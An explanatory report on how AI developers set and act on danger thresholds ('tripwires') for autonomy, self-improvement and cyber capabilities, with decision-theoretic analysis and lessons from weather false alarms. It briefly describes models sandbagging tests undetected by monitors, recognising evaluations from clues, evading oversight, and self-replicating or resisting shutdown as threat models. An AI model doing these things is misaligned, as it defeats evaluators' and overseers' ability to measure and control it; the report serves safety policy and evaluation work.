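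Google DeepMind's acceleration level is a lagging indicator, which shows a danger only once it has arrived, whereas a leading indicator changes beforehand. The company relies on its own experience because outsiders are unlikely to work harder than Google at AI research, though they might work harder to get a model to help with a cyberattack. The elicitation gap, the difference between what Google and outsiders can get a model to do, should therefore be small for AI research. But by the time AI progress has sped up substantially, the company may have little time left to improve its security.

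Neither of these levels covers a model that escapes and copies itself. Google DeepMind comes closer with a lower "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. The company then periodically assesses the risk. If it considers the risk from internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

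### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that significantly increases an existing risk of such harm is rated "High", and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI (May 2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

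OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds" set in advance. A model that crosses one is not automatically classified as High or Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers the results along with other evidence and can ask for a deeper investigation, which might include outside experts or laboratory studies. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

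The framework has a large gap on autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI split up the "Model Autonomy" category from an earlier version, and only self-improvement kept its thresholds. Long-range autonomy and self-replication became "research categories", which have no thresholds, because OpenAI thought it did not yet understand well enough how they could cause harm. If a model became able to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown well enough to cause severe harm, the listed response is to make self-replication a tracked category. OpenAI would therefore start designing the tripwire only after the model had reached the level that should have triggered it. Autonomy counts indirectly, because a model that is High or Critical in another category also needs a report on safeguards against misalignment.

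OpenAI has already applied its self-improvement thresholds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra fixed 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken researchers hours or days. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this was below the indicative threshold for High. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The new rating formally required nothing extra, because High self-improvement calls only for stronger security, which the model already needed for its High biology and Critical cybersecurity ratings.

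### A proposed halt at two months

A critic of OpenAI's framework argued in 2026 that its Critical level for self-improvement would take effect too late. Either of two conditions triggers it. The first is a superhuman research scientist, which would already be more capable than the people who had to control it. The second is development at five times the 2024 speed for "several months". If that means six months, OpenAI would make two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to stop. The critic also thought that nobody could measure the second condition reliably, because it depends on how quickly OpenAI produces a new generation of models, and OpenAI does not define a generation. Even Epoch AI's estimate of how fast training algorithms improve has a 95% confidence interval whose upper end is about three times the lower.

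The critic would instead halt development when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, with an independent body making the decision. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. The critic admitted that this threshold was somewhat arbitrary and thought it would leave about two years to prepare.

This version has a clearer indicator and a more trustworthy decision-maker, but "two months" is still ambiguous. Time horizons measure working time, and two months of full-time work is about 340 hours. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach that in about 11 months. If two months means all calendar hours, or about 1,460, they would take about 19 months. To measure this, METR would also need enough tasks that take people several months. A precise threshold makes it harder for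 a developer to evade its commitment, but no one has shown that the danger begins at two months.

### Danger shown and danger not ruled out

A tripwire can require safeguards either when evaluators have shown that a model is dangerous or when they cannot rule out that it is. In the earlier example, the model's score was between 0.4 and 1.2 hours and the threshold was one hour. Most of that interval is below the threshold, so a developer that has to act only once danger is shown would do nothing. The same developer would add safeguards if it had to act unless danger was ruled out, because part of the interval is above the threshold.

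Whether a tripwire requires evidence of danger or evidence of safety affects how well developers test. If safeguards are required only after tests show danger, developers benefit from careless testing, because a vague result creates no obligations. If developers must instead rule danger out, they can avoid costly safeguards only by producing good evidence that their model is safe.

Anthropic followed the stricter rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold for stronger safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not autonomy. The added safeguards, described by Newman and colleagues, included protection against theft of the model and against "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's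 restrictions on many kinds of request.

The precaution did not stop Anthropic from releasing the model. Companies can act on weak evidence much more easily when they can still sell the product, so the episode is little evidence of whether a company would halt development on the same grounds.

OpenAI used similar reasoning about biology in 2026. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. On one of the three, the model answered 63% of the questions correctly, and the threshold was 80%. But it had refused to answer many questions, and it might have known the answers. It exceeded the threshold only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%.

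"Cannot rule out" needs a stated level of confidence, because nobody can rule out a danger completely. METR's protocol uses 95% as an example. Without a number, the phrase could apply to a 1% chance of danger or a 60% chance. The rule also becomes less selective as models improve, because once they all pass the easy tests, evaluators cannot rule out danger for any of them and every new model gets the safeguards. That may be acceptable when the safeguard is better security, but it would be a poor way to decide on a halt.

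### Graded responses

Since the evidence about autonomy is usually weak, it makes sense to begin with responses that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. A developer can run more tests, keep fuller logs of what its agents do, or notify a government. These steps are worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. Delaying a release is more disruptive and needs better evidence, and halting development needs better evidence still. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight companies whose policies include conditions for halting development plans.

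OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 is a well-documented example. The tripwire concerned cybersecurity, but it also involved autonomy, because one way to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, a conclusion it had come to only the night before. It isolated the model more strictly, extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

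OpenAI later took more demanding measures, partly because it had tightened security in its training environments in response to the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. When a monitor reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, which applies the "not ruled out" rule to a single alert.

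OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, it published *Path to Astra* (2026), which confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

OpenAI had acted quickly and at some sacrifice, but it did not fully follow the response it had promised. Its framework called for a halt in development until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Some Astra training continued in August while OpenAI was still introducing its new controls, though these controls were arguably the specification the framework required. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, yet on August 18 it was still promising a revision.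 A moderate response that a company carries out may do more good than a halt that it finds a way to avoid, but outsiders can't hold a company to a response that it works out only when it needs one.

Graded responses also make it easy to put off the more disruptive steps, because a developer can always say it needs one more test. To prevent this, the tripwire could include a deadline, after which the developer has to treat the model as dangerous unless new tests have shown otherwise.

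### Accelerated approval of drugs

Drug regulators have long acted on provisional measures and sought to confirm them later. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had an "accelerated approval" program for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company can sell such a drug once trials show an effect on an indicator that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. For example, a cancer drug might be approved because it shrinks tumors, before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer. The company then has to run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if those trials fail.

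Confirmation often comes late. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department examined 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials and found that 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

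Companies have little reason to quickly finish testing a drug they can already sell. An AI developer would also have little reason to hurry if it could release a model based on a provisional low score and promise better tests later. If an unconfirmed high score restricts the model instead, the developer wants a follow-up test soon. But it may want a particular result, so someone else should choose the test.

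In 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval. AI regulators could similarly require developers to design, fund and schedule a follow-up test before anyone relies on the provisional test. The comparison is limited, because a follow-up test could confirm, for example, that a model can keep itself running in a sealed network, but not that it would cause a disaster outside it.

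### Tests that stop working

A tripwire fixed in advance depends on a test that may become too easy. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the tests it had used to identify High cybersecurity capability because models were scoring so high on them. On one of the replacements, which asks models to exploit known software flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. Some of that score may have come from memorization. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. In response, OpenAI built a version of the test from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

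Each new test needs a new threshold, which has to be chosen when models are already close to the danger level. OpenAI introduced three new tests of advanced biological design with the GPT-6 Astra evaluation and said that setting thresholds for them was difficult. It relied largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short of all three thresholds. This is somewhat reassuring, but it would be much more so if OpenAI had set the thresholds years earlier and models had been approaching them gradually.

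Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Sometimes the test itself contains clues. In a test that OpenAI has since retired, a model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of the model saw "single_true" in the name of a setting and worked out that only one would.

A greater worry is "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected by its monitors. The tests pushed the model to evade the monitors, so they do not show that Astra would sandbag on its own initiative. But a tripwire that depends on capability scores would miss a model that did. OpenAI's framework calls for testing methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. Such an estimate is hard to make without knowing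 how much the model held back.

### Vague wording and self-assessment

When a threshold is worded vaguely, people can disagree about whether a model has reached it. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) also reports the view that a model might have to demonstrate a more severe attack to reach that threshold, such as taking control of a computer's operating system.

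The evidence about Astra was open to interpretation too. The Critical level refers to "hardened", or well-protected, targets. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser, but experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break out of the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, saw Astra exploit previously unknown flaws in browsers and phones, but never successfully attack a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading and declared the model Critical. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have cited Irregular's result instead.

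Such choices are especially troubling when the developer makes them alone. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its advice and can decide without it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the current version of that framework, describes the new governance section as thin and the outside accountability as limited. The critic who proposed the two-month halt pointed out that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement.

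Both companies can also take their rivals into account. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind can consider the availability of similar models when it decides whether the added risk of misuse is acceptable. These rules are reasonable in that one company's restraint may achieve little, but they leave each company to judge its competitors' safety as well as its own.

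Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds and check whether models have reached them, as independent regulators do for food and medicines. The Astra case is some evidence that self-assessment can work, because OpenAI gave its own model its highest danger rating and accepted delays. But outsiders are much less likely to hear about a worrying result that a company explained away than about a threshold it says its model has crossed.

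## How conservative a threshold should be

A tripwire with a higher threshold will miss more dangerous models but hold up fewer harmless ones. Companies have published little of their reasoning about this trade-off. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification. Decision theory offers a way to work out a threshold. Its inputs are uncertain for AI, but even rough estimates show which uncertainties matter to the choice.

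### The action probability

A developer deciding on a precaution, such as delaying a release, can make two mistakes. It can take the precaution when the danger is absent, at a cost F. Or it can fail to take the precaution when the danger is present, at a net loss M, which is the harm the precaution would have averted minus what it would have cost. If the probability of danger is p, the expected loss from acting is (1 − p)F and the expected loss from not acting is pM. Acting is better when

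pM > (1 − p)F,

which is true when p is greater than

p* = F / (F + M).

This is the action probability. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. If M is 99 times F, it is 1%, and a developer who is 98% sure that the precaution is unnecessary should still take it.

Each precaution has its own F and M, and so its own action probability. F should count everything lost by taking a needless precaution, including some of the developer's credibility. F is lower for precautions that keep a choice open, because of their option value.

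If a precaution costs the same whether or not the danger is real, F + M equals the harm it averts, and p* is its cost divided by that harm. When M is 99 times F, the precaution averts harm worth 100 times its cost, so p* is 1%. If it were half as effective, it would avert harm worth 50 times its cost, and p* would double to 2%. A less effective precaution therefore requires stronger evidence of danger to justify it.

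M is the hardest quantity to estimate. For misuse by people, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks per year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from a success, then count only what AI adds. Their estimate for cyberattacks starts from a total of about $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the harm averted were proportional to that total, an action probability of 1% at $500 billion would become 5% at the bottom of the range and 0.5% at the top. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to set a figure. For automated AI research, they did not try to model the harm and instead proposed a threshold on the pace of AI progress, so M is still mostly a guess for autonomy.

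The right threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. A company that delays a release bears much of F itself, while most of M would fall on other people. If it considers only its own losses, it will set its action probability, and therefore its thresholds, too high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

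### A worked example

In an invented example, M is 99 times F, so p* is 1%. Before any test, the chance that a model has reached the danger level is 0.5%. The tripwire fires for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones.

Out of 100,000 such models, 500 are dangerous and the tripwire fires for 400 of them. It also fires for 19,900 of the 99,500 safe models. The probability of danger after an alarm is therefore

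400 / (400 + 19,900) ≈ 2%.

When the tripwire goes off, the probability is about 2%. That is above 1%, so the developer should act, although about 98% of alarms are false. When the tripwire does not go off, the probability is 100 / (100 + 79,600), or about 0.13%, so the developer should not act.

The total losses confirm this. If F is one unit, never taking the precaution loses 500 × 99 = 49,500 units, and always taking it loses 99,500. Following the tripwire loses 19,900 on false alarms and 9,900 on the 100 misses, a total of 29,800. This is 40% less than never taking the precaution, even though nearly all the alarms are false.

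The margin is not large, however. If the safeguards worked half as well, p* would be 2%, and the probability after an alarm (1.97% before rounding) would be just below it.

### Doubt about whether the measure works

The example assumes that someone knows how often the tripwire fires for dangerous models. Nobody knows this for an unvalidated measure. Suppose instead that the measure works as described with probability v, and otherwise fires 20% of the time whether or not the model is dangerous. Then

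P(alarm | dangerous) = 0.8v + 0.2(1 − v) = 0.2 + 0.6v,

P(alarm | safe) = 0.2.

An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by its likelihood ratio, 1 + 3v. The odds start at 1 to 199, and the developer should act if they rise above 1 to 99, so the ratio has to exceed 199/99, or about 2. The developer should therefore act on an alarm if v is greater than about one third.

A developer who thinks the measure is probably worthless should therefore still act on its alarm, as long as the measure has more than about a one-in-three chance of working. The developer doesn't need a precise value for v, only a judgment about whether it is above or below one third.

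For the proxy tasks described earlier, at a correlation of 0.25, flagging the top tenth on the proxy catches 19% of the most dangerous tenth and about 9% of the rest. A flag would therefore multiply the odds of danger by about 2.1, barely enough to justify acting here. The absence of a flag would lower the odds by only about 11%, so it would provide almost no reassurance.

A measure also matters only if it can move the probability of danger across p*. If the chance of danger before the test were 0.1%, an alarm from a fully working tripwire would raise it to only 0.4%, and the developer should do nothing. If the chance were 5%, the absence of an alarm would lower it to only 1.3%, and the developer should still take the precaution. This tripwire can change the decision only if the prior probability is between about 0.25% and 3.9%. Outside that range, better estimates of the measure's validity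 would not change the decision unless they led to a much stronger test.

Relaxing a precaution takes more confidence in the measure than adopting one. Suppose the prior probability is 2%, which is high enough that the developer would take the precaution without a test. The developer can safely drop the precaution only if the tripwire's failure to fire roughly halves the odds. Because a broken tripwire also stays silent 80% of the time, silence multiplies the odds by 1 − 0.75v, where v is the probability that the measure is valid. To halve the odds, v has to be above about two thirds.

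### Tests as lower bounds

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a low score deserves very little weight. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but when a model fails, evaluators have no principled way to tell how large the elicitation gap is. Tests can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

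Barnett and Thiergart's example is a test of whether models can exploit a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

They consider the problem more serious for autonomy than for misuse, because an AI acting on its own might use abilities that no human has managed to draw out. Anthropic accepted the basic point in 2023, writing that it was not possible to "truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models".

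This is logically correct, but a developer can make a decision without proof. A failed test is still evidence of safety if dangerous models usually pass. The argument is strong mainly because nobody knows how often dangerous models would fail. That uncertainty hardly matters in the worked example, because the prior probability of 0.5% is already below p* and the developer would have skipped the precaution even without a test. It matters a great deal when the prior is above p* and a low score is the developer's only reason for skipping the precaution. This will be the case for more models as capabilities improve.

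### The size of the buffer

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds allow for growth in a model's abilities between tests. A buffer also has to cover the time it takes to put safeguards in place and the chance that the test understated those abilities from the start.

Suppose capability doubles every D months, tests are T months apart, the response takes R months, and better elicitation would multiply the score by g. The early warning should then be below the danger level by a factor of

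buffer = g × 2^((T + R)/D).

If the doubling time is four months, tests are six months apart, a response takes three months and the elicitation gap is 2, the buffer is 2 × 2^2.25, or about 9.5. The warning threshold should then be roughly a tenth of the danger level. These inputs are assumptions. With the doubling time of 3.6 months found in recent time-horizon data, the buffer would be about 11.

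A two-month time horizon, about 340 working hours, has been proposed as the point for halting OpenAI's development. If that were the danger level, the warning should come at about 36 hours. Leading models had probably passed that point by November 2026.

Better preparation allows a smaller buffer. Testing every month would reduce it from 9.5 to 4, preparing the safeguards in advance would reduce it to 5.7, and doing both would reduce it to 2.4. But if the doubling time fell to two months, the buffer would have to be about 45. A developer that never recalculates its threshold could lose most of its warning time without noticing.

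A wrong guess about elicitation also changes the warning time. If the elicitation gap were 4 instead of 2, a model would cross the threshold only five months before reaching the danger level, and could reach that level a month before the next test. If there were no gap, the model would cross the threshold 13 months before reaching the danger level. The possibility of such an early warning is another reason to begin with mild responses.

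A buffer also helps when results are noisy. Anterola and colleagues describe Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people with biological protocols. Participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of a preset threshold of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so chance could explain all of these differences. Without a buffer, results of 1.97 and 2.03 could lead to different responses even if the two models were equally dangerous.

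*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends "highly conservative" thresholds because risk estimates are uncertain and tests may not draw out a model's full capabilities. It adds that a margin is especially important for models whose weights the developer intends to publish. The buffer formula supports this, because outsiders can keep finding better ways to use a model for years after its weights are public.

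### Late and missed warnings

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, simulated what happens when tests detect danger imperfectly. Their model places danger on a scale from 0 to 10, and AI systems become one unit more dangerous at each time step. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has revealed, so it can be too low but never too high. If the tests have a constant detection rate k, the chance that they have still not revealed a crossing when the system is d units past the threshold is

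e^(−kd).

In the first simulation, the threshold was at 5 and one set of tests had four times the detection rate of the other. The better tests revealed the crossing after 0.5 time steps on average, compared with 1.5 for the worse ones. The worse tests missed it in just under 10% of cases.

Bova and colleagues then assumed that evaluators had few tests for danger above level 6. The better tests still failed to detect that a system had crossed the threshold only about 10% of the time, compared with 40% for the worse ones. When the threshold was above the well-tested range, both sets of tests missed the crossing more than 80% of the time. Good tests below the threshold did not help, because they could not show that a system had passed it.

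METR's time-horizon suite had a similar weakness in mid-2026, since a threshold of 340 hours would have been far outside the range it could measure. Evaluators could address this by lowering the threshold into the well-tested range or by building harder tests. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing budget between tests near the current level of capability and tests for more severe dangers. Evaluators who concentrate entirely on a distant threshold may not see models approaching it.

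The simulations' numbers are only illustrative. More importantly, the model has no false alarms, so lowering the threshold never has a downside. The model therefore shows the risk of setting a threshold too high, but not how low to set it.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic aimed to leave a buffer by using tests that would trigger when a model's "effective compute" was still a factor of six below the level of concern. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that would be needed to train a model of the same ability if training methods had not improved.

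Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months. The effective compute of a model just under the threshold on one test could therefore quadruple before the next, leaving a factor of 1.5 in the buffer for training that continued while evaluators ran the tests. This was a small allowance, but Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached the threshold before the next level of security was ready. A pause stops the model from growing during the response, so the buffer can be smaller.

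The policy also had procedures for alarms that came too early or too late. If the real buffer turned out to be larger than sixfold, and the model was not close to dangerous, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before resuming training. If the model had already passed the danger level, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

The buffer was hard to connect to the tests. The autonomy test would use tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, such as setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it would trigger the alarm if it passed half of the tasks. Anthropic chose 50% to provide the buffer, but confirming that this corresponds to a factor of six in effective compute would require knowing how quickly the pass rate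 rises with computing power and at what point the danger begins.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because, it wrote, the science of evaluations was not "mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer" it should require. It would instead informally estimate how further training and research might change a model's results. The 2024 policy also allowed some headroom in case someone stole or modified a model in the months after testing, though Anthropic considered these effects very difficult to estimate.

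In the same revision that stopped specifying a buffer, Anthropic extended the time limit between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to test thoroughly. The fourfold trigger remained, so the change mattered mainly for improvements made after a model's initial training. If those improvements doubled a model's abilities every four months, the extra three months would require a buffer about 1.7 times as large.

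Anthropic had good reason to think that six was a guess. It also decided in 2024 that its original autonomy threshold had been too low, since abilities at that level did not require the stronger safeguards. But uncertainty about the right buffer is not evidence that a small one is enough. The company could have published a range, such as 4 to 20, and the assumptions behind it, which outsiders could have checked as models improved. A figure in a policy or law needs to be easy to revise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes this point about the thresholds that trigger audits, and gives the computing power used in a model's initial training as an example of a measure that can go wrong.

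### Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

Companies that follow the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for the most advanced AI models must include a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but the Code does not specify its size. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, this "safety margin" must allow for improvements in capability after the test, tests that do not draw out everything the model can do, and safeguards that fail or that someone gets around. The first two correspond to the growth and elicitation terms in the buffer formula. The third means that a company cannot treat a risk as acceptable merely because it has safeguards in place.

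Companies must also divide each major risk into measurable levels, including at least one the model has not reached. They must estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher level than any so far. Before putting a model on the market, they must explain to the EU's AI Office why its risks are acceptable and detail the margins they used. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose the acceptable level of risk themselves but must set it in advance, so they cannot loosen it as a release approaches.

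A company could therefore comply with a buffer of 2 or 10, as long as it could justify the choice. The AI Office could compare companies more easily if each reported its testing interval, its response time, and the growth rate and elicitation gap it assumed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that developers often fail to include the margins that regulatory documents require.

### Deciding without probabilities

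Some people will not accept any figure for the prior probability or for v. Two rules avoid the prior, but both have serious weaknesses.

Minimax regret compares each policy with the best choice in hindsight and picks the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall. In the worked example, always taking the precaution loses at most 1 unit, which happens when the model is safe. Never taking it loses 99 units when the model is dangerous. Following the tripwire loses 0.2 × 99 = 19.8 units on average when the model is dangerous, because the tripwire misses a fifth of such models. Under this rule, the best policy is therefore to always take the precaution. Following the tripwire would be better only if the tripwire missed no more than about 1% of dangerous models.

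Minimax regret also depends on which scenarios people include. Suppose someone adds a scenario in which the precaution causes a loss of 200 units, perhaps because a reckless competitor takes the lead. Always taking the precaution would then have the largest possible regret of the three policies, however unlikely that scenario is.

The other rule caps the miss rate. For example, a developer might lower its threshold until the tripwire misses at most 5% of dangerous models, and accept any number of false alarms. The table shows this rule's effect in the worked example, assuming that safe and dangerous models' scores follow bell curves of equal width. Losses are per 100,000 models, in units of F.

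| Policy | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 100% | 0% | 49,500 |
| Threshold with the lowest loss | 33% | 10% | 27,000 |
| Original tripwire | 20% | 20% | 29,800 |
| Misses capped at 5% | 5% | 48% | 50,700 |
| Always act | 0% | 100% | 99,500 |

When the prior probability of danger is 0.5%, the 5% cap does slightly worse than having no tripwire, because it leads to so many needless precautions. The best threshold is less conservative than the original and misses a third of dangerous models. If the prior were 2%, the 5% cap would do better than the original tripwire, losing 57,400 rather than 59,200. The threshold should be more conservative when danger is more likely, and a fixed cap on misses does not adjust for this.

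A cap on the miss rate is also hard to enforce, because measuring that rate requires models already known to be dangerous. In practice, developers have relied on the "not ruled out" rule instead. Anthropic's 2024 policy applied it to any model that the company could not show was unlikely to reach a danger level without surprising advances in widely available techniques. OpenAI used similar reasoning about GPT-5 in 2025, when it had no definitive evidence that the model could give novices meaningful help in creating biological threats, as Anterola and colleagues report. Without a stated level of confidence, the rule does not cap the miss rate at any particular figure.

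## What false alarms cost and whether they destroy trust

A tripwire can be worth following even if 98% of its alarms are false, as in the worked example with an action probability of 1%. But that example did not include lost credibility. If people stop listening after too many false alarms, each false alarm also makes later, correct warnings less useful.

### Direct and indirect costs

A false alarm leads to delay, lost benefits for users in the meantime, and money and computing power wasted on unnecessary safeguards. These direct effects mostly end when the precaution does. Indirectly, a false alarm may also make people fail to respond to the next warning.

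Suppose each false alarm lowers the chance that people act on a later, real warning by δ, and q real dangers of the same size are still to come. If F is the direct cost and M is the net loss from failing to act on a real danger, the full cost of the false alarm is

F′ = F + δqM.

In the worked example, M is 99 times F and an alarm raises the probability of danger to about 2%. If one real danger is still to come, acting on the alarm is no longer worthwhile once δ exceeds about one percentage point. The developer cannot tell in advance which alarms are false, so it has to weigh the expected loss of trust whenever it decides whether to act on one.

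Higher stakes normally justify acting on a smaller probability of danger. Here that works only up to a point, because the cost of lost trust grows with the stakes too. As M becomes very large, the action probability approaches

δq / (1 + δq)

instead of zero. If δ is five percentage points and one real danger is still to come, no precaution is worthwhile below a 4.8% chance of danger, however bad the harm would be.

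This applies only to alarms that people notice. A developer that responds to a high score by quietly keeping fuller logs risks little public trust. For a public alarm, it matters a lot whether δ is closer to zero or to five points. Nobody has measured δ for AI, and most of the evidence comes from weather warnings.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, but the ratio varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) uses this variation to test whether tornadoes kill and injure more people where false alarms are common. It analyzes casualties from 1986 to 2004, controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength and how much warning people had. When the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries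 14% to 32% higher.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find the loss of response that this result would suggest. They surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and compared the answers with five years of warnings in each person's county. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they had taken protective action after a warning. A rough calculation from the published results suggests that a one-standard-deviation rise in a county's false-alarm ratio lowered the odds of taking action by no more than 4% in one pair of surveys and 8% in the other.

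The results may differ partly because Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, while Lim and colleagues relied on what survivors remembered and chose to report. People who ignored a warning may not admit it, and those who died could not answer. Simmons and Sutter, however, could not observe how anyone responded to a warning. Places with many false alarms may have more deaths for a reason their analysis did not capture, such as weaker buildings. The studies also cover different periods, and by 2016 many people could get warnings on their phones.

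The surveys also cast doubt on how the effect would work, because people are unlikely to lose trust over a ratio they don't notice. Participants guessed on average that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, but the actual average for their counties was about 87%, and their guesses had no correlation with the actual ratios. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to take action, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely do both. Asked how they would react to a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to follow future warnings, and 38% said they would second-guess them.

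Other evidence suggests some loss of trust. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier national survey of 804 people found that people took less protective action in counties with more false alarms. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that warnings become less effective over time for hazards with a high false-alarm ratio. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, where residents stopped going to the evacuation site after repeated alarms.

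Even if the effect is real, issuing fewer warnings may not save lives. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that reducing false alarms has merit. But the 2009 analysis found that false alarms and shorter notice had effects of about the same size, so forecasters would gain nothing by trading one for the other. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less willing to respond to future warnings. An AI developer that raises its threshold to protect its credibility could therefore lose more credibility from a single miss than it saved.

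### An experiment with icy roads

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

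The 354 participants whose results LeClerc analyzed each made 60 decisions about whether to apply salt before a possible freeze. Most received advice from a computer program. Depending on the group, the program recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. At the 10% threshold, 68% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms, compared with 53% at the 40% threshold. Some participants also saw the chance of freezing.

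Trust rose only from 2.3 to 2.8 on a six-point scale as false alarms became rarer. Decisions were worst at the 10% threshold. But for participants who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change their trust, their decisions or how often they followed the advice.

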